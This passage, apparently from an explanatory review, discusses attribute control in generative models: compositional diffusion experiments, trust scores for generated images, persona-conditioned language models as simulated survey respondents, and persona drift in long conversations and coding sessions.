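The average was 52.38%, but some missing combinations came out right more than 90% of the time and others almost never. Certain colours failed with many digits. If the weight λ is too high, the model satisfies the penalty by ignoring the condition altogether.

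CoInD also produced more varied samples when only one attribute was requested. Gaudi and colleagues requested the digit 4 from models trained on the non-uniform data and measured the entropy of the colours in the samples, which would be 3.32 bits if all ten colours were equally common. The entropy was 1.71 bits for the standard model and 2.63 bits for CoInD. Their description of the data implies about 3.0 bits for the training images of each digit, so the standard model's samples were less varied in colour than its training images.

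However, more varied samples are not always closer to p(x|a). CoInD aims for samples in which the attributes vary independently. In the collection of 1,000 photos, this would push the share of men among blond people from 10% towards 50%. That shift is suitable for editing the hair in a photo, but not for sampling from the blond photos.

Users can also exclude an attribute, for example by asking for a 4 that is not green. The sampler then subtracts the score for "green", which amounts to weighting each image by 1/p(green|x) when the correct weight is 1 − p(green|x). If two images have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001 of being green, their correct weights are nearly equal, but the approximation gives the second image 100 times the weight of the first. With partial support, CoInD raised adherence for excluded colours from 5.09% to 53.28%.

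### Beards on blond women

On faces, the results depended heavily on which combination was missing. Gaudi and colleagues trained models on CelebA without any smiling men, then requested smiling men. With direct requests, CoInD raised adherence from 2.51% to 8.63%. When they instead added the scores for "smiling" and "male", adherence was 8.79% with CoInD, lower than the 10.55% with the standard model and the 24.20% with separate models.

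The paper nevertheless reports an improvement, partly because CoInD's images had a lower Fréchet inception distance from real photos of smiling men (43.76) than the standard model's images did (95.41). But a photo of an unsmiling man closely resembles one of a smiling man, so a model can do fairly well on this measure while leaving out the smile.

Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Compositional World Knowledge Leads to High Utility Synthetic Data*, repeated the experiment with no blond women in the training photos, so every blond person was a man. When they requested blond women, the standard model sometimes added beards, because it had learned to associate blond hair with men's facial features. This leakage comes from a correlation in the data, whereas guidance can cause attribute amplification even when attributes are unrelated.

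Adherence was 96.58% for a model trained on all combinations and 41.33% for one trained without blond women. CoInD raised the 41.33% to 85.43%. It is unclear why CoInD worked so much better here than for smiling men. Gaudi and colleagues suggest that smiles are hard to control because they occupy a small part of the picture.

They also used the generated faces to train a classifier for blond hair, with all four combinations of hair colour and sex equally common. Accuracy on the group where the classifier did worst was 55.8% with the standard model's images and 80.7% with CoInD's. Among the compared methods that trained on the real, incomplete data, the best reached 73.3%. But overall accuracy was lower with CoInD's images (84.1%) than with the standard model's (90.0%), so a user who cares mainly about average accuracy on the test set would do better with the standard model.

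### When one attribute works against another

A model may treat two attributes as conflicting even though real people can have both. After training without smiling men, for example, making a face more clearly male makes a smile less likely. One remedy is to give the weaker attribute more weight:

score = ∇ log p(x|male) + γ · [∇ log p(x|smiling) − ∇ log p(x)]

At γ = 1 this is the plain sum, and a higher γ adds weight only to the smile. Gaudi and colleagues raised γ from 1 to 6. With CoInD, the men's smiles widened from slight to showing teeth, a classifier detected them more often, and the Fréchet inception distance hardly changed. In the standard model, the same setting also added long hair, earrings and make-up. Extra weight on one attribute therefore also strengthens any others that the model has not learned to separate from it.

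### Which object has which attribute

When a picture has several objects, the model must also give each attribute to the right object, a problem called attribute binding. A red cube beside a blue sphere and a blue cube beside a red sphere have the same four attributes. Adding the scores for "red", "blue", "cube" and "sphere" gives the same total for both scenes, so the sampler has no information about which object should be red.

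Labels that identify the object as well as the colour can solve this. Each image in the Shapes3D dataset shows a single shape in a simple room, with separate labels for floor colour, wall colour, and the object's colour, size, shape and orientation. On combinations missing from training, adding six scores got every attribute right in 51.56% of the standard model's images and 91.10% of CoInD's. Requesting all six labels together raised these figures to 95.88% and 99.57%. Missing combinations are therefore not always difficult to generate, at least in simple computer-generated scenes.

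In a text prompt, the grammar indicates which word belongs to which object, and splitting the prompt into separate attributes discards that information. Splitting can also lower adherence to the prompt when there is only one object. Gaudi and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 model, on captioned CelebA photos that included no smiling men. The single prompt "photo of a smiling male celebrity" gave 56.57% adherence. Adding the scores of one prompt for a smiling celebrity and another for a male celebrity gave 14.19%, or 49.15% with CoInD. The model had almost certainly seen smiling men in its original training, so the experiment did not test a truly new combination. Because the experiment used an old model and single faces, it is also a poor guide to how current generators handle scenes with several objects.

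### Why data cannot settle an unseen combination

In these experiments, the researchers had removed real examples of a combination from the training data and could compare the output with them. A user who requests a truly new combination has no such examples. Demirel, Maiorca and colleagues (2026) ask how much can be learned about the quality of such samples from the training data alone, in *Assessing Sample Quality in Conditional Generation under Compositional Shift*.

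They first note informally that if a combination of attributes never occurs in the data, the data does not determine that combination's distribution. Suppose a collection of photos contains blond women, dark-haired women and dark-haired men, but no blond men. Blond men might look like other men apart from their hair, or they might all wear hats. The collection would be the same in either case, so no method that uses only the collection can tell which is true, however many photos it has. No score based on this data can therefore show that generated images of blond men follow the true p(x|blond, man).

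Additional assumptions can remove the ambiguity. CoInD's penalty, for example, implies that changing hair colour has the same effect on men as on women. The data cannot confirm this assumption for the missing combination.

### Reference coverage

Demirel and colleagues therefore set a more modest goal. Even without knowing what the full combination looks like, one may be able to judge whether a sample is closer to "smiling" than to "not smiling", and likewise for each other attribute.

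Requesting several attributes at once requires data that separates their effects. Suppose there are four yes-or-no attributes and the data contains only samples with none of them (0000) and samples with all four (1111). The average difference between the two groups could come entirely from the first attribute or equally from all four, and more samples of the same two kinds would not show which.

Reference coverage avoids this problem. The data must include one reference combination, plus every combination that differs from it in exactly one attribute. With 0000 as the reference, the others are 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001, so the condition needs 5 of the 16 combinations. Each comparison with the reference then shows the effect of one attribute while the rest stay fixed. In general, the number needed is

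1 + Σₖ (nₖ − 1)

where nₖ is the number of values that attribute k can take. For ten yes-or-no attributes, this is 11 of the 1,024 combinations.

No smaller set would work without further assumptions. The first combination includes one value of each attribute. To separate the effects, each later combination must differ from an earlier one in only one attribute, so it can add at most one new value. The formula counts the values that remain to be added after the first combination.

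Coverage makes certain comparisons possible, but the generator can still fail. The data without smiling men meets the coverage condition, with unsmiling women as the reference, yet the standard model produced smiling men in only 2.51% of direct requests for them. The number of digit-colour pairs, 19, is also the minimum (1 + 9 + 9), although the pairs form a chain instead of sharing one reference.

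### A trust score for single samples

Demirel and colleagues turn these comparisons into a score for each generated image. A pre-trained image network first converts the image into a list of features, y. The score then combines two measurements:

- Realism, R, is the distance of y from the average real image, adjusted for how much real images vary in each direction.
- Faithfulness, F, compares y with the average features of real images that have the requested value and of those that have another value. For each attribute, the program subtracts the distance to the nearest alternative from the distance to the requested value, then averages the results over the attributes.

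The program rescales both measurements so that a typical real image gets about 0, then adds them to get the trust score, T = R + F. Despite the name, a lower score is better. Suppose an image has a distance of 3 from "smiling" and 7 from "not smiling". The difference is −4, which correctly places the image closer to "smiling". If real smiling faces average −6 with a standard deviation of 2, the rescaled value is +1, so this face is a less clear example of smiling than most real ones.

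The theory compares only images within the reference combination, but the actual score uses all real images with a given value because this gives more stable averages. On real images, the two versions agreed in at least 99% of cases for each of four facial attributes. For 20 gene treatments in cell images, many of which look alike, they agreed in only 80%.

### Results on faces and cells

The face experiment used four CelebA attributes: male, smiling, blond and wearing glasses. The models trained on the five combinations that reference coverage requires, then generated 1,000 images for each of the 16 possible combinations.

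The cell images came from RxRx1, a collection of fluorescence microscope pictures. It combines four cell types with 1,138 treatments that each suppress a gene, which gives 4,552 combinations. Demirel and colleagues tested 25 combinations the models had seen and 25 they had not. Of the 25 unseen combinations, 18 use control treatments, so the test covers few of the experimental treatments that a biologist would want to explore.

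The researchers discarded generated images that scored worse than 95% of real images. To check this selection, they measured the kernel inception distance, which is similar to the Fréchet inception distance, between the kept images and real images of the requested combinations. They compared the results with those for a random selection that had the same number of images per combination. The ranges cover three versions of the generator.

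| | Faces | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| Images kept | 55–59% | 4–6% |
| Reduction in distance to real images | 39–44% | 39–42% |
| Correlation between average score and distance | 0.96 | 0.87–0.90 |

The correlation means the score ranked the combinations in nearly the right order of difficulty without using real examples of the unseen ones. Among the faces, quality generally fell for requests further from the training combinations, but images for some unseen combinations were about as good as those for seen ones. For cells, the acceptance rate was so low that a user would have to generate roughly 20 images to keep one.

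The score and the distance mostly relied on the same image network, which could make them appear to agree more than they do. Demirel and colleagues therefore repeated the cell test with CellProfiler, a program that measures the shape and texture of individual cells. On unseen combinations, selection removed 18 to 29% of the images' excess distance from real cells. For the generator with the smallest gain, the confidence interval for the unadjusted distance just included zero.

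For one generator, a classifier trained on the best-scoring tenth of images identified cell types with 89.7% accuracy, compared with 88.7% for one trained on randomly selected images and 80.3% for one trained on the worst-scoring tenth. This suggests that the score is more useful for removing bad images than for finding exceptionally good ones.

With three simpler scores, including an attribute classifier's confidence, nearly every image passed under the same 95% rule. One of these scores, based on the most similar real images, ranked the combinations about as well as the trust score but could not be used to identify which images to reject.

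The trust score can also reduce computation, because a small network can estimate an image's features from the diffusion model's internal values before the image is finished. On faces, scoring after 83 of the 250 denoising steps still reduced the distance by 33%, so the program could stop generating bad images at that point.

### A microscopy network that misjudged cells

The trust score failed with OpenPhenom, a network designed for microscope images. The average score had almost no correlation (about 0.05) with the distance to real images.

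The failure came from how the score adjusts for variation. OpenPhenom describes each image with 2,304 numbers, but images of the same kind differ along only about four independent directions. One direction, unrelated to cell type or treatment, accounts for 62% of the variation. The score divides by the normal variation in each direction, so it greatly magnifies tiny differences, mostly noise, in the roughly 2,300 directions where real images hardly vary.

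OpenPhenom's features distinguished cell types about as well as those of the general-purpose network DINOv3, so a developer would not have noticed the failure from classification accuracy. Demirel and colleagues found it by comparing the scores with real images of the requested combinations. A user requesting a new combination doesn't have such images, but could hold out some known combinations and run the same check on them.

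Even with suitable features, the score measures each attribute separately. If suppressing a gene has an unusual effect in only one cell type, an image that shows this effect correctly may get a poor score because it differs from the averages for that gene and that cell type. A biologist looking for surprises could lose some of the most interesting images.

### Funny and persuasive text

Users can ask a language model for several attributes in a single prompt, without a formula for combining them. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) tested whether asking for a second attribute weakens control over the first. They chose three pairs that writers might want to set separately: humour and persuasiveness, clarity and politeness, and assertiveness and formality.

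Llama 3.2 (11 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (12 billion) and Qwen3 (14 billion) each wrote arguments, stories and descriptions of structured data, with 75 examples per task. The prompt specified each attribute's strength on a scale from 0 to 4. GPT-4.1 then compared the five texts two at a time, in both orders, and judged which showed more of the attribute. The results are correlations between the judged and requested rankings, where 1 is a perfect match.

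The table gives average correlations for stories. In the "with" columns, the prompt also set the second attribute to a random level for each text.

| Model | Humour alone | Humour with persuasiveness | Clarity alone | Clarity with politeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.45 | −0.07 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

Llama lost most of its control over humour, while Qwen3 lost very little. The title therefore overstates the result for the best model, which also kept a correlation of 0.83 for persuasiveness when the level of humour varied. Labroo and colleagues suggest that larger models or more instruction training may help. Size alone probably doesn't explain the gap between Llama and Gemma, which differ by only about a billion parameters. All three are small compared with the leading models of 2026, which may lose a different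 amount of control.

Varying the second attribute accounts for only part of the loss. When Labroo and colleagues changed the level of humour but kept persuasiveness constant, Llama's correlation for humour was still only 0.36. Merely mentioning persuasiveness apparently disrupted the model's response to the humour setting.

Clarity was difficult to control even alone. In arguments, Llama's correlation for clarity was −0.02 when clarity was the only attribute requested, so adding a second attribute could not have weakened its control. Some attributes may also interfere with each other, since a joke can make an argument harder to follow. Labroo and colleagues reply that a user can still reasonably ask for a particular level of each, and that a good method should follow both settings. However, their measure tests only the order of the texts. A model could score 1 with five almost equally funny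 stories, as long as the judge could tell which was slightly funnier.

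## Language models conditioned on a person's attributes

Researchers can prompt a language model to answer survey questions as a person with chosen attributes. The prompt contains a short profile, called a persona, such as "You are a 70-year-old woman from Ohio who votes Republican", followed by a survey question and its answer options. Repeating this for many personas produces a simulated survey, which the researchers compare with the answers of real respondents. Here the condition a is the persona, and p(x|a) is the distribution of answers among real people who fit it. Unlike control tags, which developers fix during training, a persona can combine any attributes that a user can describe in words.

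Argyle and colleagues popularized the method in 2023. They gave GPT-3 detailed profiles of Americans and called its answers "silicon samples". In some settings, these samples came close to the distribution of real answers within subgroups, a property they named algorithmic fidelity. If this held generally, researchers could pretest questionnaires or study hard-to-recruit groups at a small fraction of the usual cost. GPT-3 is now obsolete, and researchers have since tested the claim in more detail on newer models.

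### Why the most common answer is not enough

The earlier simulated survey of 70-year-olds produced 100% support for a policy instead of 60%, so its most common answer was correct but its distribution was not. Total variation distance (TVD) measures this error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' shares. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Here the share of supporters is 0.4 too high and the share of everyone else is 0.4 too low, so the TVD is (0.4 + 0.4)/2 = 0.4.

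Some common scores can be higher for a simulator that gets a group's distribution of answers wrong than for one that gets it right. Suppose 60% of a group answers yes to a question and 40% answers no, and a researcher pairs each simulated person with a real one and counts how often their answers match. A simulator that always answers yes matches 60% of the time. One that answers yes 60% of the time and no 40% of the time matches only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time on average.

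Averages can also hide a loss of variety. If half of a group chooses 1 on a five-point scale and half chooses 5, the average is 3, the same as if everyone had chosen 3. Researchers therefore report the spread ratio as well, which is the standard deviation of the simulated answers divided by that of the human answers. A ratio below 1 means that the simulated answers vary less than the human ones.

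### A test on the World Values Survey

A persona is useful only if it improves on the model's default answers. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) tested whether personas do this, using 31 questions from the World Values Survey. The personas described the survey's American respondents by eight attributes: gender, age, education, employment, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity. Two open-weight models answered each question with and without the persona, giving more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs.

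The table shows the share of answers that exactly match the real respondent's, and a second score that gives partial credit for nearby answers on an ordered scale.

| | Exact matches | With partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.273 | 0.537 |
| Llama-2-13B, no persona | 0.370 | 0.621 |
| Llama-2-13B, persona | 0.366 | 0.612 |
| Qwen3-4B, no persona | 0.391 | 0.627 |
| Qwen3-4B, persona | 0.398 | 0.627 |

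Both models did better than guessing, but the persona made no statistically significant difference to either. It barely changed the scores on most questions, though it did give both models more exact matches on confidence in the United Nations.

The persona helped most with some of the groups that the default answers fitted worst. Among the 45 respondents with the least education, the share of exact matches rose from 0.329 to 0.362 for Llama and from 0.337 to 0.361 for Qwen. It also rose in both models for unemployed people and people with low incomes. The largest drop was for Llama among people who had never had a job, from 0.392 to 0.306.

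Taday Morocho and colleagues conclude that personas can shift errors onto small groups, and their abstract describes significant harm "in many cases". Their results only weakly support this. About six of more than 180 subgroup comparisons differ at the 10% significance level, and chance would produce around 18 if the tests were independent.

The scores also can't show whether the personas added variety, because a simulator that always gives the most common answer can match more respondents than one that reproduces the real spread of answers. The models are small, and Llama-2 dates from 2023, so the test is good evidence that personas did little for these two models, but it doesn't show how well larger current models do.

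### SimBench and digital twins

SimBench, a benchmark by Hu and colleagues, pools 20 datasets with participants from more than 130 countries. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (Özkan, 2026) reports that the best model scored about 40.8 out of 100 on SimBench, and that giving models more computation while they answered did not improve their scores.

A digital twin is a stricter test of conditioning, because the model has to answer as one real person rather than as a typical member of a group. In a large study of digital twins that Özkan cites, the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. Each twin's answers correlated only weakly with those of the person it represented (about 0.2), so the twins accounted for about 4% (0.2²) of the variation between people.

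Some error is unavoidable because people do not always give the same answer twice. But if a person's answers on two occasions correlate at 0.8, a perfect predictor of their stable opinion could correlate with their answers at √0.8, or about 0.89. Human inconsistency therefore explains little of the gap.

### Opinions that fit together too well

A simulated survey can match the human distribution on every question and still be wrong about how often people hold particular opinions together. Suppose half of a group supports a carbon tax and half supports more spending on veterans. If the two opinions are unrelated, a quarter of the group supports both. A simulator that assigns both opinions to the same half gets each total right, but half of its simulated group supports both, so the opinions look linked when they aren't.

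In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) looked for this error in three American surveys. Their personas specified age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The table shows the results for a survey about five issues, including climate and veterans' care, as ratios to the human value. Two samples of real people also differ by chance, so the last column gives the range of the same ratio between human samples.

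| | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1-Sol | Human samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between unrelated issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 | 0.98–1.08 |
| Gap between the parties | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 | 0.98–1.09 |
| Spread within a party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 1.00–1.04 |
| Variation explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 | 1.01–1.20 |

In the models' simulated public, party membership determines most opinions, and almost everyone follows a consistent partisan line. Research on public opinion since the 1960s has found that most citizens form their views issue by issue, and that mainly the politically engaged minority is this consistent.

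GPT-6.1-Sol, the strongest of the three models, has the largest errors, so better models alone may not solve the problem. However, it answered all of a persona's questions in one call, while the other two models answered each question separately. Having its earlier answers in context may have made its answers more consistent.

### Random answers look like variety

Making the answers more random, for instance by raising the temperature, a setting that gives unlikely answers a better chance, weakens the correlations only by adding noise. If simulated people's answers to the same question correlate at only 0.5 between two independent attempts, a correlation of 0.6 between two questions shrinks to about 0.3. The public then looks less partisan, although the underlying opinions are as partisan as before.

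Asking the same question twice reveals the difference. Bang and colleagues calculate reliability as the share of the variation in answers that comes from lasting differences between people:

reliability = variation between people / (variation between people + random variation within a person)

They divide this by the value for real respondents, most of whom answered the same questions again ten days later. Qwen personas given a higher temperature, instructions to be diverse, or invented life stories reached only 33 to 59% of human reliability. Real respondents switched sides on an issue in 8.1% of cases and these personas in 14.9 to 18.1%, so a researcher who surveyed the personas twice would report a change in opinion that never happened.

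### Giving personas lasting differences

The alternative that Bang and colleagues propose adds stable differences between people who have the same party and demographic profile. It has four steps:

1. Give each persona a random level of political engagement, priorities among six values such as tradition and security, and views that differ from its party's line on particular issues. Less engaged personas differ on more issues.
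2. Ask each question and read the model's probability for every answer option.
3. Raise these probabilities to the power 1/0.15 and rescale them, so that a 60/40 split becomes about 94/6 and the persona answers consistently.
4. Shift the answers of the whole simulated group until their totals match the human totals within each party.

The first step creates fictional people, so the method cannot predict what a given real respondent would say. It is meant to make the group vary realistically.

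The researchers judged the simulation by comparing its table of correlations between questions with the human one. The distance between two human samples sets a noise floor, the error that even a perfect simulator would have. They compared the methods at 90% of human reliability, because otherwise random answers would again look like an improvement.

| Survey | Noise floor | Qwen, new method | Qwen, best alternative | Gemma, new method | Gemma, best alternative |
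|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five policy issues | 1.10 | 1.65 | 2.15 | 1.70 | 2.16 |
| General Social Survey | 0.72 | 1.11 | 1.36 | 0.95 | 1.39 |
| Federal spending | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

The new method had the lowest error in all six comparisons. It removed 18% to 66% of the best alternative's error above the floor, so substantial error remains. The smallest gain, for Gemma on federal spending, is also the least certain, because the method beat all alternatives in only 76% of random subsamples.

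The method needs the total for each answer within each party, but not individual answers from the target survey. A pollster who wants to replace a survey may not have these totals. Users must also name every issue in advance and have access to the model's answer probabilities. GPT-6.1-Sol did not provide these probabilities, so the third step was impossible. Without that step, the method did worse than the alternative when given party totals (an error of 2.22 compared with 1.91), but better when given only totals for the whole population.

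It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the language model. In one check, Bang and colleagues shifted the ordinary personas' answers directly by the same random amounts, without giving those amounts to the model. On the policy survey, this lowered Qwen's error from 2.51 to 1.74, close to the full method's 1.65. Gemma's error fell only from 2.51 to 2.46, compared with 1.70 for the full method.

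Personas with realistic variety can still overreact to what they read. Reading a news-style message about an issue moved real people's opinions by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. The opinions of Qwen's ordinary personas moved by 0.64, and those of personas with lasting differences by 0.39 to 0.48. Someone who tested a campaign message on either kind of persona would greatly overestimate its effect.

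### Personas built from behaviour

Another way to get varied personas is to derive them from records of real people. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to write a profile of each person from their film reviews, shopping history or survey answers, and to infer their demographic attributes. For each demographic group in a target survey, they then chose 30 matching personas, had the model predict a distribution of answers for each persona, and averaged the predictions.

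The table compares some of these personas with a prompt that states a single attribute, such as "You are male". It shows the TVD from the real group's answers, where lower is better.

| Source of the persona | General Social Survey | Pew opinion survey | Social science experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stated attribute | 0.151 | 0.178 | 0.204 |
| Film reviews | 0.169 | 0.197 | 0.203 |
| Shopping history | 0.163 | 0.189 | 0.208 |
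| Another Pew survey, inferred attributes | 0.184 | 0.195 | 0.209 |
| Another Pew survey, recorded attributes | 0.159 | 0.172 | 0.188 |

Personas from outside data rarely beat the single attribute, even though they contain far more detail. This was partly because the model inferred attributes wrongly and so placed people in the wrong groups. Assigning the same personas by recorded attributes consistently reduced the error. The best personas assigned this way beat the single attribute on three of the five target surveys.

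Answers from the target survey worked best. Lee and colleagues built personas from part of the General Social Survey and used them to predict answers to the remaining questions. The personas predicted answers better than the single attribute did once they included at least 40% of the questions. With 80%, the error fell by 5 to 15% across three different splits of the questions (from 0.131 to 0.111, from 0.147 to 0.139 and from 0.169 to 0.153).

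This is a small gain for so much data, since a researcher with those answers has already surveyed the population. The method could still estimate answers to questions that were not in the survey. Lee and colleagues compare the methods with one another rather than with a second human sample, so the figures do not show how close the best personas come to the noise floor.

### Asking for the whole distribution

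A researcher who needs only the group's distribution can ask the model for it directly, for example by asking what percentage of 70-year-olds would choose each option. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) reports that an earlier comparison by Meister and colleagues found these stated distributions closer to human answers than distributions built from repeated individual answers. The models could often describe a group's opinions accurately but failed to reproduce them when answering as its members.

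Özkan tested this with Turkish respondents to the World Values Survey and three families of models. Asking the models for the distribution of answers lowered the total variation distance (TVD) by 0.07 to 0.10. However, the spread ratio rose from 0.40–0.56 to 1.26–1.37, so the answers went from varying too little to varying too much. A correction that narrows the distribution without changing its average brought the ratio to 1.11 and slightly improved the match.

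He also compared the two approaches on invented scenarios with several options. When 40 personas based on real respondents each made a choice, the most popular option received 69% of the choices on average. When the model estimated the distribution directly, its top option received 36%. No real people took part in these scenarios, so the comparison does not show which approach is closer to human behaviour.

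A test on a past Turkish election did have a human benchmark, the official result. The distribution the model stated was only 0.051 from that result, while the simulated voters gave the largest party 88.0% instead of 42.6%. The election took place before the model's training data ended, so the model could have recalled the result. Özkan therefore treats the accurate stated distribution as memory and the inaccurate simulated vote as a failed simulation.

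Direct estimates need the fewest resources of these methods, because they take one call to the model and no data on individual respondents. But a separate distribution for each question doesn't show which answers belong to the same person, so it can't be used to study how opinions correlate or to supply a character for a conversation.

Fine-tuning on real answers takes more resources and can move the error from one group to another. Czolgowski and Iyasele measured how well three models reproduced the answers of 63 groups from the United States, Poland and China. They then fine-tuned each model on the five groups it simulated worst, using fewer than 1,200 training examples. For Bielik, a Polish model, the average error fell by 16.8% and all five groups improved. Its worst errors shifted from Americans to older Chinese people, and none of the original five groups remained among the worst.

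### Measuring drift in conversations

A model simulating a patient or student has to stay in character through a whole conversation, whereas a survey question needs only one answer. Models often fail to stay in character, and the gradual loss of the requested attributes as the conversation gets longer is called drift.

One way to measure it is to ask the same questions about the character before and during the conversation. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, ask about the character's concerns, emotions and motivations. A separate model turns each answer into a vector, and the researchers calculate

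drift = 1 − cosine similarity(answer before the conversation, answer at turn t)

The result is zero when the two vectors point in the same direction. It is easy to compute, but it can count a legitimate change as drift, such as someone becoming less worried after receiving helpful advice.

Direct questions can also miss drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models still described their character correctly when asked, but gradually stopped behaving like it. The study therefore rated behaviour in conversations where four language models each played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) telling a friend about the school day. After every four turns, four judges, also language models, rated only the latest part of the conversation on 18 symptoms from a clinical questionnaire, giving a total score from 0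 to 54.

Without any remedy, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 within 28 turns, so the character had lost most of its visible symptoms. The baseline is the model's own behaviour at the start. A real student's symptoms might also become less noticeable during a conversation, for instance after a change of subject, but the study has no human conversations to check this.

### Does attention fade?

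Li and colleagues found in 2024 that models could drift significantly from an assigned persona within eight rounds of conversation, and suggested that attention decay contributes to this. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each new token draws on earlier text through attention weights that add up to one. If every token received equal weight, a 100-token persona would get half of the attention in a 200-token context but only 5% in a 2,000-token context. Real weights are far from equal, but a longer conversation still adds text that can draw attention away from the persona.

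Li and colleagues also proposed a remedy that reserves a minimum share of attention for the system prompt. The explanation fits the finding that repeating the persona helps, and Leins and colleagues describe their results as compatible with it. However, they did not measure attention, and repeating the persona could help for other reasons.

Attention decay is unlikely to explain all drift, because some of it comes from confusion about roles. When two language models talk to each other, each can lose track of which lines are its own and begin to echo its partner. Luo and Laban store the conversation once and relabel it for each model, marking every line as its own or its partner's without changing the text or its order. In a test with 50 personas, changing only these labels consistently reduced drift in all three models. The largest effect, on GPT-4o-mini's answers about emotions, was 0.75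 standard deviations. Human raters found no more echoing.

### Drift during long coding sessions

Models can also drift from the manner their developers trained into them. A model might say in a new chat that it has no favourite programming language, but answer "Python" after hours of programming. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this drift in records of real sessions where an AI system wrote and tested software. They copied a session at several points and asked questions only in the copies, so the questions could not influence the session itself.

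A language model rated each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully in the usual assistant manner). The researchers then repeated the questions after meaningless filler text as long as the session. The difference between the two scores measures the drift caused by the session's content rather than its length.

They tested 23 models on one long session. For 17 of them, the score was at least 0.30 lower after the real session than after the filler. Claude Haiku 4.5's score dropped by 0.83, while Claude Opus 4.1 showed no clear drift and Command R7B scored 0.15 higher after the session. In a later extension, Claude Opus 5's score dropped by 1.20 and GPT-6's by almost nothing. Neither a model's developer nor its use of extended reasoning predicted drift well.

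The session came from a Claude model, so most of the other models were continuing a conversation they had not written. Some may have copied Claude's style rather than drifted on their own.

In a larger test with 57 sessions, the average drop for Claude Sonnet 5 was smaller, at 0.165. Five families of judges disagreed even on whether the average effect was positive or negative, and their combined estimate was only about 1% of the scale. The judges agreed more on which models drifted more. In a check without a judge, some models also wrote much longer answers after the session, and the four Anthropic models more often broke an instruction to output a single command.

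Drift was already present a tenth of the way through the sessions and declined slightly afterwards, which does not fit a gradual loss of attention. Unrelated sessions had a similar effect, but the filler did not. Real working conversation therefore seems to set a new tone early. This may not apply to assigned characters, since Ding and colleagues measured only departures from the default assistant.

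### Reminders, compaction and fine-tuning

The ADHD study gives the most direct comparison of reminders. Each reminder stayed in the model's context only for the next reply. The last column shows how much more slowly the symptom score fell with each remedy than without one, counting from the eighth turn, when reminders could begin.

| Remedy | First score | Final score | Slower decline by |
|---|---|---|---|
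| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder when drift is detected | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona when drift is detected | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Instruction about specific behaviour | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Repeating the full persona worked somewhat better than a short reminder to follow it. Reminding the model only when a judge detected drift had no clear advantage over a fixed schedule. With the fixed schedules, scores roughly held steady over intervals with a reminder and fell by about five points over intervals without one. The intervals without a reminder include the steep initial decline, which exaggerates the difference, but the benefit of a reminder still seems to fade quickly.

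The last remedy was much more effective. A separate model compared the character's recent behaviour with its initial behaviour and wrote a new instruction about what had changed. But this model received the scores for the same 18 symptoms that determined the result, so its instructions could target those symptoms directly. Even with this help, the score fell by nearly eight points. Human raters or a different questionnaire would show whether the character as a whole had become more stable.

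In the coding sessions, a single exchange of about 78 tokens brought almost every model's score back to nearly the maximum. The exchange told the model that it was an AI assistant without preferences, which is close to the judge's criterion, and showed it a correctly formatted answer. On new formatting tasks, a similarly structured exchange that did not mention the persona helped just as much, so the reminder seems to improve instruction following in general.

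Compaction, which replaces the earlier conversation with a summary to save space, had almost no effect on drift, so a shorter history is evidently not enough to restore the model's original manner. Over 169 compactions, the average drift changed by −0.03 points on the three-point scale, within the ±0.08 range that Ding and colleagues had set in advance as equivalent to no change.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it works without reminders during the conversation. Leins and colleagues report that Abdulhai and colleagues reduced inconsistency by more than 55% in 2025 by rewarding models for staying in character over many turns. The two studies measured different things, so their results can't be used to rank fine-tuning against repeating the persona or giving specific instructions.

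Training a model on real speech can make its simulation of a person more accurate without making it more stable. Merrill and Srivastava (*Point of Order*, 2025) fine-tuned three models on transcripts of court hearings, school board meetings and council meetings, and had them simulate the participants. A classifier accepted 53 to 61% of the fine-tuned models' lines as the right person's speech, compared with 26 to 38% for models given only a detailed prompt.

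To measure drift, they compared the acceptance rates in the first and last tenths of each simulated meeting. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rate changed by 14 percentage points with fine-tuning and 2 without. For Llama, it changed by 4 points in both cases, and for Qwen, by 9 with fine-tuning and 7 without. These results don't suggest that fine-tuning reduced drift. However, the simulations kept only the latest 1,024 tokens of the conversation, so the models never had to stay in character with a long history in context.

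## Measuring whether samples have the requested attribute

Most of the adherence figures so far come from an attribute classifier or from a larger model acting as a judge. People usually label samples more reliably, but labelling tens of thousands of them takes a lot of time and money. Researchers therefore generate samples for a condition, run a classifier on each one and report the share it classifies as having the attribute. That share can be well above or below the true adherence, depending on the classifier's mistakes and on whether the same classifier was also used to generate the samples.

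### When the evaluator has already influenced the samples

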